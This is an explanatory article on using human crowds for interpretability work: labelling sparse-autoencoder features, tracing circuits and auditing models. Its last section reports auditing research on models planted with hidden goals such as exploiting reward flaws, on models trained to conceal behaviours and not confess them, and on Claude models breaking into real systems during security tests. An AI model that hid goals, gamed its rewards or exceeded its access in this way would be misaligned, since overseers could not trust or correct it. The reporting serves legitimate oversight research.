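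Other researchers have relied on experts. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) introduced a new type of autoencoder and tested whether its features were as easy to understand as those of the standard type. Expert raters judged 150 features from one language model and 192 from another. The study was double-blind, so the raters didn't know which type had produced a feature. The two types received similar ratings, and the researchers couldn't determine whether either was better.

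A panel this small could detect only a large difference. If 80 per cent of one type's features were interpretable and 85 per cent of the other's, a study would need about 900 features of each type to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Few experts would volunteer to read that many, but a paid crowd could do it in days. Comparing two methods also requires only a reliable average, so mistakes on single features would matter less than they do in a reference work like Neuronpedia. The crowd would still have to read features accurately enough that its errors didn't hide a small difference.

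More recent studies, such as *Beyond Top Activations* and one by Jin and colleagues, have used people mainly to check automatic methods. In LLM Labyrinth, a puzzle game that uses data from Neuronpedia, the features are already labeled, and players try to pick the smallest set that still accounts for a model's answer.

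## Can people still compete with language models at labelling features?

People can't compete with language models on price, and the best recent comparison found almost no difference in quality. Human judgement is still useful for checking the models' labels. A few thousand judgements help a lot with that, whereas labelling one large dictionary by hand would take about 100 million.

### 1,700 years of work

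The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues built for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, has 34 million features. Suppose three people each spend two minutes reading the passages for a feature and writing a label:

34,000,000 × 3 × 2 minutes = 3.4 million hours

At 2,000 hours a year, this is 1,700 years of full-time work, or 26 times the hours that 100,000 volunteers gave to the seven Zooniverse projects in Sauermann and Franzoni's study. The figure of two minutes per description is a guess. MILAN's workers took about 30 seconds, which would cut the total to 425 years, but they were describing pictures, which are quicker to take in than fifteen snippets of text.

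Checking the labels would cost even more. At the $0.72 per label that Oikarinen and colleagues first reported, checking all 34 million would cost $24 million, and at their revised price, $73 million. Both prices depend on using SigLIP to pick out the informative images. They also come from image models, where a worker can often answer at a glance, so checking labels for text features would probably cost more.

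Many newer dictionaries are much smaller. Neuronpedia has one with about 262,000 features for a single layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) works with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but have features that can affect several layers. The prices it gives imply 524,288 features for a Llama model and 425,984 for a Gemma model. Labelling the larger set at the same pace would take 26 working years, which a well-funded project could manage.

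But researchers keep making new dictionaries. By March 2025 Neuronpedia held more than 60 million features and similar directions from 11 models, according to Lin.

### How a machine labels a million features

The pipeline that Paulo and colleagues released in 2024 follows roughly the same steps as a human labeller:

1. The model under study processes 10 million tokens of text, and a program records where each feature is active.
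2. For each feature, the program picks 40 passages of 32 tokens in which the feature is active, marks the activating tokens and adds their strengths.
3. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the passages and writes a short label.
4. A language model scores the label by detection, judging from the label alone which of 100 other passages activate the feature.

The price of a label depends mainly on how much text the labelling model has to read. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) gives the formula:

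cost per label = P_in × (T_prompt + T_feature) + P_out × T_out

P_in and P_out are the prices of one input token and one output token. T_prompt, T_feature and T_out are the numbers of tokens in the instructions, the passages and the label. Suppose the instructions and passages total 1,500 tokens and the label is 30. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, so a million labels would cost $243. With GPT-4o, the full-sized version, they would cost $4,050.

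Writing the labels is very cheap. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their own at $200 per million, which may be a little low. The passages alone come to 1,280 tokens per feature, and reading them at the price the team seems to have used for scoring would cost about $440 per million features.

Scoring the labels by detection with Llama costs $5,880 per million features, about 30 times as much as writing them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, detection scoring costs about $55,000. Simulation scoring, done one token at a time with Claude, would cost nearly $2.2 million.

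Later studies paid more per feature because they used more expensive models or more thorough checks. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) spent about $50 on 540 features with GPT-4.1. Of this, $5 went on writing the labels and $45 on scoring each of them in two ways. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* puts the cost of labelling and evaluating a feature at $0.0235. The table applies these prices to the 34-million-feature dictionary, along with what MILAN's workers earned:

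| Who does the work | Task | Cost per feature | Cost for 34 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, MILAN | Write three labels | $0.24 | $8.2 million |
| Crowdworkers, 2025 estimate | Check one label | $0.72 | $24 million |
| Crowdworkers, 2026 estimate | Check one label | $2.16 | $73 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2024 | Write one label and check it | $0.0061 | $0.2 million |
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | Write one label and check it twice | $0.093 | $3.1 million |
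| Language model, 2026 | Write one label and check it | $0.0235 | $0.8 million |

The tasks are not identical, and the human checks were more demanding than detection scoring. Even so, writing and checking a label with the most expensive automated method in the table costs less than half of what MILAN's workers earned for just writing one.

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* reduces the number of features that need labels by first discarding those that contribute little to the model's answers. Across 2,000 prompts, about 4,400 different features of the Llama model remained. Labelling and evaluating them cost about $103, whereas doing the same for the full dictionary would have cost $12,321.

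### Who writes better labels?

People could still compete in 2023, when OpenAI hired contractors to label GPT-2's neurons and found that their labels were better than GPT-4's. People were also better at using a label to predict a neuron's activations, according to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

GPT-4's labels scored poorly partly because neurons were clearly hard for any labeller to explain. The labels for neurons in one layer had an average simulation score of 0.147. When OpenAI's researchers searched that layer for directions that were easy to explain, the average rose to 0.718, although a search for high scores is bound to find some.

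By 2024 the gap had mostly closed, at least for sparse autoencoder features. EleutherAI had language models label 350 features of GPT-2, while one of its researchers, Gonçalo Paulo, labelled 35. The human and machine labels were similar, but 35 features are too few to detect a modest difference. The team also noted that people don't necessarily write labels with detection or fuzzing scores in mind. A label that a person finds helpful may therefore score worse than a clumsy one. Paulo and colleagues later reported that labels from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama scored about equally well, and that both were similar to a person's.

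The study by Jin and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, gives a more exact comparison. Its three annotators and GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, were each given the same 450 predictions to make about new snippets, 15 for each of 30 features. The annotators' answers matched the model's 97.3 per cent of the time on average, and individual annotators ranged from 96.7 to 97.8 per cent.

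Jin and colleagues don't report which side was right more often, but the two sides disagreed on only 2.7 per cent of yes-or-no questions, so neither can have been more than 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the other. They also don't say whether the three people had labelled features before. Experts might have done better, but much stronger models than GPT-5-mini have also appeared since.

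The researchers also scored each feature by how well its activity could be predicted. The scores from people's answers and from GPT-5-mini's correlated at 0.74 on average, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across the three annotators. This is lower than the match rate might suggest, probably because most features scored near the top, so one different answer out of 15 could change their order. With only 30 features, the true correlation could easily be anywhere from 0.52 to 0.87. GPT-5-mini can therefore replace a person for estimating a dictionary's average quality, but it is less reliable for deciding which of two features is easier to understand.

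Machine labels still have obvious weaknesses. On Neuronpedia, GPT-5-mini describes one feature of GPT-OSS-20B as sentences that report factual information, data or research findings, which could apply to a great deal of text. GPT-5 gave three separate features in the same layer of that model almost the same label, the marker that opens a text. The labels may be accurate, but they don't show how the features differ. The site shows the same few Italian words as an example for all three, so a person who saw only that example couldn't distinguish them either.

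### Labelling a feature without any passages

Some features have few or no examples for a labeller to read. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found that an average of 15 per cent of the features in a layer were never active in their 10 million tokens of text. They used short passages, and with longer ones the share fell to 5 per cent. That still leaves thousands of features with no examples for either a person or a language model to use.

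The model under study can sometimes label such a feature directly. In one method that Paulo and colleagues mention, researchers ask the model what a placeholder word means. While the model processes the question, they insert the feature into its internal activity at the position of that word. The model then continues the text as if the placeholder meant whatever the feature represents.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to label features well. The method inserts a feature's direction partway through the model and adjusts the later layers until the model produces a good description. Once trained, the model needs only the direction, not passages of text. It can describe features it never saw in training, including features from other dictionaries of the same model, and a small added component extends it to other language models. Lin and Chanin's result with natural language autoencoders,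 which turn activations into English, also suggests that models can be trained to label features well.

People can't describe a feature from its direction alone, because to them a direction is just a list of thousands of numbers. A language model's description can be fluent but wrong, and the usual check is to compare it with passages that activate the feature. A direct description is most useful, and hardest to check, for features with no such passages.

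### Agents that test their own labels

Other systems test and revise their first label, as a careful researcher would. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an agent that takes a label and writes 12 sentences that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It runs them all through the model, looks at where the label failed, and revises the label. After several rounds, it ranks all the versions on seven measures.

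One feature's first label described expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting, but the feature responds to informal French. All four revised labels mentioned French and ranked above the original. The agent could not decide whether another feature responded to code and equations or to scientific language, so it flagged that feature as having several meanings, an option that players of the Neuronpedia game did not have.

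A revised label ranked first for 64 per cent of features when GPT-4o mini wrote the labels, 79 per cent when Gemini 2.5 Pro did, and 83 per cent when Claude 4 Sonnet did, though Claude was tested on only 60 features. These win rates alone don't show that revision helps much, because up to four revised labels competed with one original. If all five were equally good and the ranking were random, a revised label would win 80 per cent of the time, or less often if the revised labels resembled one another, as they often do. The agent also used the same measures to guide its revisions and to pick the winner. The French example is better evidence, because the agent found something specific during revision that the original label had missed.

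This kind of testing costs about $0.006 per feature with a cheap model, which is 34 times the price of a single attempt, and less than $0.13 with frontier models. Even at $0.13 per feature, testing the whole 34-million-feature dictionary would cost about $4.4 million. A person could run the same experiments by typing sentences into Neuronpedia, but several rounds of 24 sentences would take far longer than two minutes.

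### Do people make different mistakes?

People can help label features even if they are no more accurate than language models. If the two make different mistakes, a person can catch some of the errors that a model misses.

Jin and colleagues' results suggest that people would miss most of GPT-5-mini's errors. The model's predictions were wrong about 7.8 per cent of the time in the main tests of the two types of autoencoder that the annotators' features came from. If its error rate was the same on the 30 features that people labelled, they must have made the same mistake on at least 5.1 per cent of predictions, because they disagreed with the model on only 2.7 per cent. People therefore shared about two-thirds or more of the model's errors. If both had been wrong equally often but independently, they would have disagreed on about 14 per cent of predictions.

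The likely cause is that both had read the same snippets. If the fifteen strongest examples misrepresent a feature, they will mislead both a person and a language model. A crowdworker who pastes the snippets into a chatbot has almost no chance of noticing something new. A person has a better chance if they can run new experiments, or if they know a subject or language that the model handles badly.

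A second language model is a cheaper source of independent opinion. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used two models from different companies, Qwen and Mistral, and had each write labels and test the other's. The tests included passages in which the feature is off but a similar feature is on. These would expose a label that is too broad, such as "dogs" for a guide-dog feature, far more often than random passages do. Models from different companies may still have learned the same habits from similar text, and only an outside check could reveal that.

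### People as a standard for the machines

Small human studies can show researchers which automatic scores to trust. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages, on a scale from 1 (unrelated) to 4 (describes the activating words). They then compared these ratings with five automatic scores:

| Automatic score | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
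| Simulation | 0.60 |
| Detection | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | 0.34 |
| Embedding | 0.32 |

Surprisal measures whether the label makes a passage easier for a language model to predict. Embedding uses a small language model to measure how similar the label and the passage are. Embedding is by far the cheapest of the five, at about $500 per million features, and researchers might have been tempted to rely on it without the human ratings.

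*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used people to check texts written by a language model. The model wrote new texts resembling those that activate a feature, and the study counted how many of them activated it too. When a text didn't, either the feature was unreliable or the model had written a poor imitation. Annotators who didn't know where the texts came from judged 62 of these failures and rated 79 per cent of them indistinguishable from real examples. They gave the same rating to 83 per cent of the texts that did activate the feature. Most of the failures therefore came from unreliable features. The study chose features that were easy to understand, so the result may not hold for harder ones.

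People can also test whether a label is useful to a reader. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people used labels from a model trained to write them to pick which of two similar texts activated a feature. They were right an average of 43.67 times out of 50, where guessing would give 25. Labels from the other methods tested led to fewer correct choices.

None of these studies needed a large crowd, and a bigger dictionary wouldn't change that. A researcher needs a random sample of about 9,600 labels to estimate the share of good ones to within one percentage point, whether the dictionary has 500,000 features or 34 million. Checking them at $2.16 each would cost about $21,000. The researcher would also have to correct for the raters' own mistakes and take a new sample whenever the labelling method changed. But the sample gives only an average, so it would not identify the particular bad label that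 might mislead an auditor.

### Would 1,000 people be worth paying?

In 2021, before GPT-4 had labelled any neurons, Chris Olah suggested using more people to solve the problem of scale. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he says that "throwing 1,000 people at systematically auditing things doesn't seem entirely crazy" once neural networks are used where the stakes are high. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asks why not 10,000 or 100,000, Olah points out that many people already work on internet security.

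Olah argues from the stakes and doesn't mention the cost of training a model, but a large AI company could plausibly afford human labelling. A thousand people could label the 34-million-feature dictionary in 1.7 years, for about $41 million in wages at $12 an hour. By then, the company would probably have replaced the model. The same money would pay for a language model to label and check about 1.7 billion features at the 2026 price.

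Olah also had doubts about automation, partly because Olah likes the idea of humans understanding things, and partly because combining several immature methods creates more places where something can go wrong. The second concern still applies when one model writes a label and another scores it. Huang and colleagues later found that even GPT-4's highest-scoring labels were often wrong. This concern is a good reason to have people check some of the labels, but a weak reason to have them write every label.

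The plan to use more people relied partly on the hope that larger models would have clearer features. Early evidence on neurons did not support this. Bau Lab's notes report that label scores fell sharply as the labelled model got bigger, and Zimmermann and colleagues found no improvement with size in image models.

Some researchers have since given up on reading a whole model. According to Wiblin's introduction to a later interview, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the founders of the field, no longer sees a way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. If he is right, most features will never matter enough for a person to look at them, and human effort is better spent on a short list. Having three people label each of the 4,400 features that survived pruning in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* would take 440 hours in total and cost about $5,300 at $12 an hour. The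 language model labelled them for $103, but a company might pay the difference for a second opinion on the features behind an important decision.

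## Can circuit analysis be cut into tasks small enough for a crowd?

Circuit analysis can only partly be cut into tasks small enough for a crowd. A newcomer could label many of the features in a circuit or run a test someone else designed, but working out how the features fit together requires seeing the whole circuit. A trained researcher can often do that in an hour or two, so giving each skilled volunteer a whole circuit would make more sense than dividing one circuit among many people.

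### From Dallas to Austin

One way to trace a circuit is to build an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which while a model processed one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model had first identified the state as Texas or had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

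A program builds the graph, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder and put its features in place of the model's neurons. The one for Haiku has 30 million features. The influence of feature s on feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is the weight of the connection on this prompt. Feature t becomes active when all the influences on it add up to more than a threshold. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "say a capital" feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 1. They contribute 2 and 3, for a total of 5. If the threshold is 4, neither could activate "say Austin" without the other.

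The features don't reproduce the model's activity exactly, so the graph also contains "error nodes". These stand for whatever the features leave out, and nobody can interpret them.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of links. The program therefore prunes it, keeping the nodes that matter most to the answer. It rescales the links so that those leading into each node add up to 1, then counts influence along paths of every length:

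B = R + R² + R³ + …

R is the table of rescaled links, R² covers paths of two steps, R³ covers paths of three, and so on. If "Dallas" supplies 30 per cent of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies 40 per cent of the input to "say Austin", then the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" supplies 12 per cent of the input to "say Austin". Pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links.

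A researcher then labels the remaining features. Early-layer features often respond to particular words and late-layer ones often promote particular words, so both are easy to label. Features in the middle layers are more abstract, and the researcher may have to look at what they connect to as well as the passages that activate them. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

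Next, the researcher groups features that play the same role on this prompt. One feature responds to passages about Texas law and government, but law has little to do with a question about Dallas, so the researcher groups this feature with the other Texas features. Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways of automating this step, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

Once Lindsey and colleagues had grouped the features, the graph suggested that both of their explanations were right. One path ran from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", with the "capital" features also contributing, and another ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin".

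The graph describes the transcoder's version of the model, so the researchers had to check the graph against the model itself. They fixed their labels and groups before looking at any results. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", it gave answers that weren't capitals. Tracing the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas gave them a set of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated "California" on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

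### Hours of work, and the prompts that fail

According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained analyst can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) puts the total at a few hours, even for prompts of tens of words.

These times apply when the method works. It gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. If the failures took as long as the successes, each success would require four to eight hours of work, including the failed attempts, before any testing.

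Many failures occur because the graph leaves out attention, the process that determines which earlier words the model draws on. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the model's answer, B, to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model identified 1945 as correct. In another case, a disguised request for harmful software, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes.

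An experienced researcher can recognise a hopeless graph and move on, but a newcomer who finds nothing won't know whether they missed something or there was nothing to find. Players of the Neuronpedia game felt the same uncertainty about neurons with several meanings.

The steps differ in how much of the graph a person needs to understand:

| Step | Could a newcomer do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Build and prune the graph | Yes, because a program does the work |
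| Label features tied to particular words | Yes, from example passages |
| Label abstract features | Sometimes, but often only with their connections in view |
| Group the features | No, because the groups depend on what the model is doing on this prompt |
| Form a hypothesis | No |
| Run a test | Yes, once somebody has decided which features to change |
| Judge the result | Yes, if somebody has written down what to expect |

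### What a feature reads from and writes to

An Eyewire player could usually colour one cube correctly without seeing the rest of the cell. A feature is harder to judge by itself, because its role in a circuit depends on which features it reads from and which it writes to.

Ameisen and colleagues at first mislabeled a feature when they studied how models add numbers such as 36 and 59. The feature responds when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. Because a 5 came next in the example passages, the researchers thought the feature represented a sum ending in 5, but it actually feeds into the features for such sums. A vote among readers would not have corrected the mistake, since they would all have seen the same 5s. The researchers could correct it because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and see when the feature was active. Nobody can list every request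 that a model might refuse, so mistakes about refusal features are much harder to find.

A correct label can also leave out the property that matters in a circuit. Ameisen and colleagues gave a model the name of an invented organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, and it completed the abbreviation NDAG. Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. "The word 'digital'" would be a correct label for them, but only the word's first letter mattered in this circuit. To see that, a person would have to know that the model was writing an abbreviation.

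### Ought's experiment with film reviews

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether a group can judge a complicated argument when each person sees only a small part of it. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using several subclaims, each backed by short quotes from the review. Another expert added quotes that might undermine the argument.

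Each judge saw one step, which was either the main claim with its subclaims or one subclaim with its quotes, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged every step. A claim counted as true only if all its steps passed. Ought compared this with two simpler versions:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
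| The claim with quotes, in one step | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of a longer argument | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51 per cent of the time. The longer arguments did somewhat better, but not clearly better than a single step with quotes. Ought also chose the rules for combining the answers after seeing the data. The rule used for the bottom row in effect let the most sceptical judge of each step decide. Under a more ordinary rule, which used the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates and a pass mark of 50 per cent, accuracy fell to 59 per cent.

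The judges rarely accepted a false claim under the stricter rule, but they rejected more than half of the true ones, as one would expect when every step has to pass. The longer arguments averaged about four steps. If a sound step passes 81 per cent of the time, all four pass only 43 per cent of the time (0.81⁴), which is close to what Ought found. True claims about a circuit would be rejected even more often if the argument for them needed more steps.

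Many of the mistakes came from missing context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "kids" and "brats", and judges who saw only those words could easily assume they were teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, as other parts of the review made clear, for example by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But this evidence was too scattered to fit into a short quote. Under the ordinary rule, judges accepted nine false arguments, and in eight of them they had failed to notice that important evidence was missing.

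Ought expected larger arguments, clearer instructions and written rebuttals to improve the results, and they might, since the study was small and exploratory. But the task was much easier than tracing a circuit. A person can read a whole film review in a few minutes, and Ought relied on experts who had read the full reviews to decide which claims were true.

### A proof of 15,000 pages

Experts have divided some enormous tasks among themselves. About a hundred mathematicians shared the work of proving the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetry groups. Their proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In 2012, Georges Gonthier and colleagues finished a computer-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a major step in the classification.

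A team can divide up a computer-checked proof because each piece has an exact statement and a program can check its proof. Someone who needs an earlier result can rely on its statement without knowing how a colleague proved it. Ought's judges, by contrast, had to assume that the subclaims were true, and a vague subclaim could hide a gap in the argument.

Feature labels are more like Ought's subclaims than like mathematical statements. The closest thing circuit analysis has to a proof checker is the kind of test that changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento", and it is much less exact. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once, check whether the effects go in the expected direction, and choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Several accounts of the same circuit could pass such a test. If someone invented an exact check, both people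 and AI agents could use it.

### People who solve networks for fun

A small skilled crowd already exists. The trading firm Jane Street published a neural network with all its weights and challenged people to work out what it did. The network output 0 for almost every input. One solver, a final-year university student named Alex, heard about the challenge from a roommate who had given up after two nights.

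Alex noticed that all the weights were whole numbers, so somebody must have designed the network by hand. From the last two layers, he worked out that it compared a 16-byte number with a stored one. He then spent hours tracing smaller circuits and found none that he could understand. He simplified the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and tried to solve it by computer, but the program never finished.

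After many days, he considered what kind of network would make a good puzzle and guessed that this one might contain a hash function, a procedure that turns text into a number and is very hard to reverse. A plot of the layers' widths showed the same pattern repeated 32 times, and with some help from ChatGPT he saw that this fit a hash function. He then compared outputs and identified the function as md5. The input he needed was two English words, which he found by computer search once he used a long enough word list.

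The decisive clue was in the shape of the whole network, so someone tracing only a small part would not have seen it. Once Alex knew the algorithm, the rest of the work became much easier to divide. He could match groups of neurons to the variables in md5 one at a time, and in two days he tracked down a bug that affected inputs longer than 32 characters. Jane Street had not known about the bug, although it had known the answer to the puzzle from the beginning.

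The researcher Stephen Casper set two challenges with secret answers, and a pair of interpretability researchers solved both after working on them at a hackathon. In one, a network sorted images of handwritten digits into two classes by an unknown rule, and Casper supplied a picture of a 1 as a clue. When the pair plotted the activity of a layer of 200 neurons, the images formed a V, with one class at the point and the other along the two arms.

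They then found that 48 neurons responded to images resembling the clue, 31 responded to images resembling its negative, and 121 did nothing useful. The network put images that strongly resembled the clue or its negative in one class and everything else in the other. This rule matched 96.2 per cent of the network's decisions, and Casper confirmed it. A newcomer could have sorted the 200 neurons into these groups by eye, but only after the plot had shown there were two patterns to look for.

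Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offers smaller problems, released monthly except for a break in summer 2026. One network counts the different symbols in a list of ten, and another finds the largest number in a list. Solvers know the task and have to find the algorithm. The networks learned their algorithms in training, so the lab may not know them either. The puzzle page doesn't list solvers or solving times.

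Hackathon entrants usually choose their own questions, and nobody knows the answers in advance. Apart Research and Neel Nanda hosted *The Interpretability Hackathon*, which attracted 25 entries. One team studied how a small network finds the smallest number in a list, and another studied serious failures in Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition model. The entries received 217 ratings, about nine each. Raters can identify careful work, but unlike Casper, they can't confirm that a circuit is right.

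In each case, one person or a small team took on a whole problem. Most of the networks were also tiny or, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku, built to be solvable. When Alex was stuck, he relied on knowing that his network had a neat answer.

### What the public has done with circuit tracing

Since May 2025, anyone has been able to try the method on real language models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free software library and a version on Neuronpedia's website. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters and that the website requires no programming. A visitor types in a prompt, prunes the graph, and labels and groups the features. Neuronpedia later let visitors test their hypotheses by changing single features or whole groups.

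People had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the site by the time Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues reviewed the field with researchers from five organisations. Generating a graph takes little effort, so the count doesn't show how many people went on to analyse one. Analysing all 7,000 at one to two hours each would take one person 3.5 to 7 working years.

Much of the published work repeats earlier findings on smaller models. Researchers found the same path from Dallas through Texas to Austin in the small model Gemma 2 2B. The interpretability company Goodfire chose a task in GPT-2 whose circuit other researchers had already worked out. After "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a number above 11. Goodfire found features that help with this, but also one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. Goodfire's account of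 the circuit differed somewhat from the earlier one, partly because many of the features it found responded only to a narrow range of years.

Researchers have also made new findings. Hanna and Mueller studied how a small Llama model reads "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". They found features that track where a clause ends, and changing those features changed how the model continued the sentence. But specialists did this work, and Hanna had helped write the software.

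A crowd could still share the work if each person studied a different prompt. A graph covers only one prompt, such as adding 57 and 39, so researchers have to compare many graphs to find out how a model adds in general. At one to two hours each, a hundred trained volunteers working five hours a week could study 250 to 500 graphs a week. If a quarter of these gave any insight, as in Anthropic's study, the volunteers would produce roughly 60 to 125 useful but still untested results a week. Eyewire II's proofreaders already do careful work in sittings nearly this long, although most of them are paid.

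Combining the results would be harder than it is for nerve cells. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say 'during'" into several narrower features. Two volunteers working on different prompts could therefore find the same mechanism, made of different features, and not realise it was the same.

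The review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues lists merging graphs and automating their analysis as open problems. By 2026, other researchers had released software that groups the parts of a graph and labels each group. Outsiders are also writing such tools. Michael Kenney's Circuit-Motifs, one of the community projects that Neuronpedia listed in 2026, searches attribution graphs for recurring patterns of connections and can do so before anyone has labelled the features.

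## What could a crowd add to a safety audit of a large model?

A crowd could add little to the search for dangerous features, because a large model has too many features for people to read until software has filtered them. It could help more with checking the short list that remains. People could also compete to find hidden behaviour in open models, where the organisers know the right answer. Audits of unreleased commercial models will probably stay with AI agents and small, vetted teams, since companies keep much of the evidence private.

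### Finding 20 features among 34 million

A safety audit doesn't need a full catalogue of a model's features. It needs the few that bear on dangerous or hidden behaviour. Suppose a dictionary of 34 million features contains 20 of these, and volunteers label 100,000 features at random. On average, the number of important ones they find is

20 × 100,000 / 34,000,000 = 0.06

They would have to repeat the whole project about 17 times to expect a single find.

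Now suppose a program first picks 100,000 candidates, perhaps by searching machine-written labels for words such as "deceive", and keeps 16 of the 20 important features. Each candidate then goes to one rater, who is wrong 13 per cent of the time, the error rate that Oikarinen and colleagues first reported. The raters will flag about 14 of the 16 important features, along with about 13,000 harmless ones.

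The filter raises the share of important features from one in 1.7 million to one in 6,250, a 272-fold improvement, while a single rater's "yes" improves the odds less than sevenfold. If three raters had to agree, about 10 important features and 220 false alarms would remain, and an expert could read that list in a day. This estimate assumes that raters err independently. The rating would take 300,000 judgements, or 10,000 hours at two minutes each, compared with 102 million judgements without the filter.

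Raters can't recover the four features that the filter missed. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2026 when it searched its records for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts turned up three incidents. The scan relied on a search by AI agents, which had missed some transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and identified a fourth incident among them.

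Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, cut these to 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. It found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. At one minute per transcript, reviewing the 9.2 million would have taken one person 77 years of full-time work.

A dictionary may also lack the important features. If dictionaries for real models were as incomplete as most of those Korznikov and colleagues tested on artificial activity, only about two of 20 dangerous concepts would have a feature to label.

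### What auditors have found

Researchers test auditing methods with games in which one team plants a bad habit in a model and another team tries to discover it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, the model had a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in how its training rewarded it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the goal.

Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and inspect its features. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent succeeded 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions, and tended to stick to its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent. At least one of four independent agents would succeed about 43 per cent of the time, so the pooled agents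 did no better than four independent ones would with a judge who always recognised the right answer. The agents may have made the same mistakes, or the pooling may have failed to pick out the right answer. A crowd of human auditors could have both problems.

Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning that game. In one example, the agent used interpretability to guess that a model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed the guess.

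AuditBench gives a less favourable picture of features. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises only Anthropic's researchers. The team used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits. No human team could replace the agent, because people who have learned a model's hidden behaviour can't investigate it again as if they didn't know.

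The agent made ten guesses at the end of each audit and succeeded if one was right. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tools had a second language model write many varied prompts for the model under study:

| What the model had to do with the prompts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continue a piece of plain text | 58.0% |
| Write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
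| Finish an answer whose opening words it was given | 51.6% |

None of these requires access to the model's features, though all need more control than an ordinary chat window gives. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any of the four types of model.

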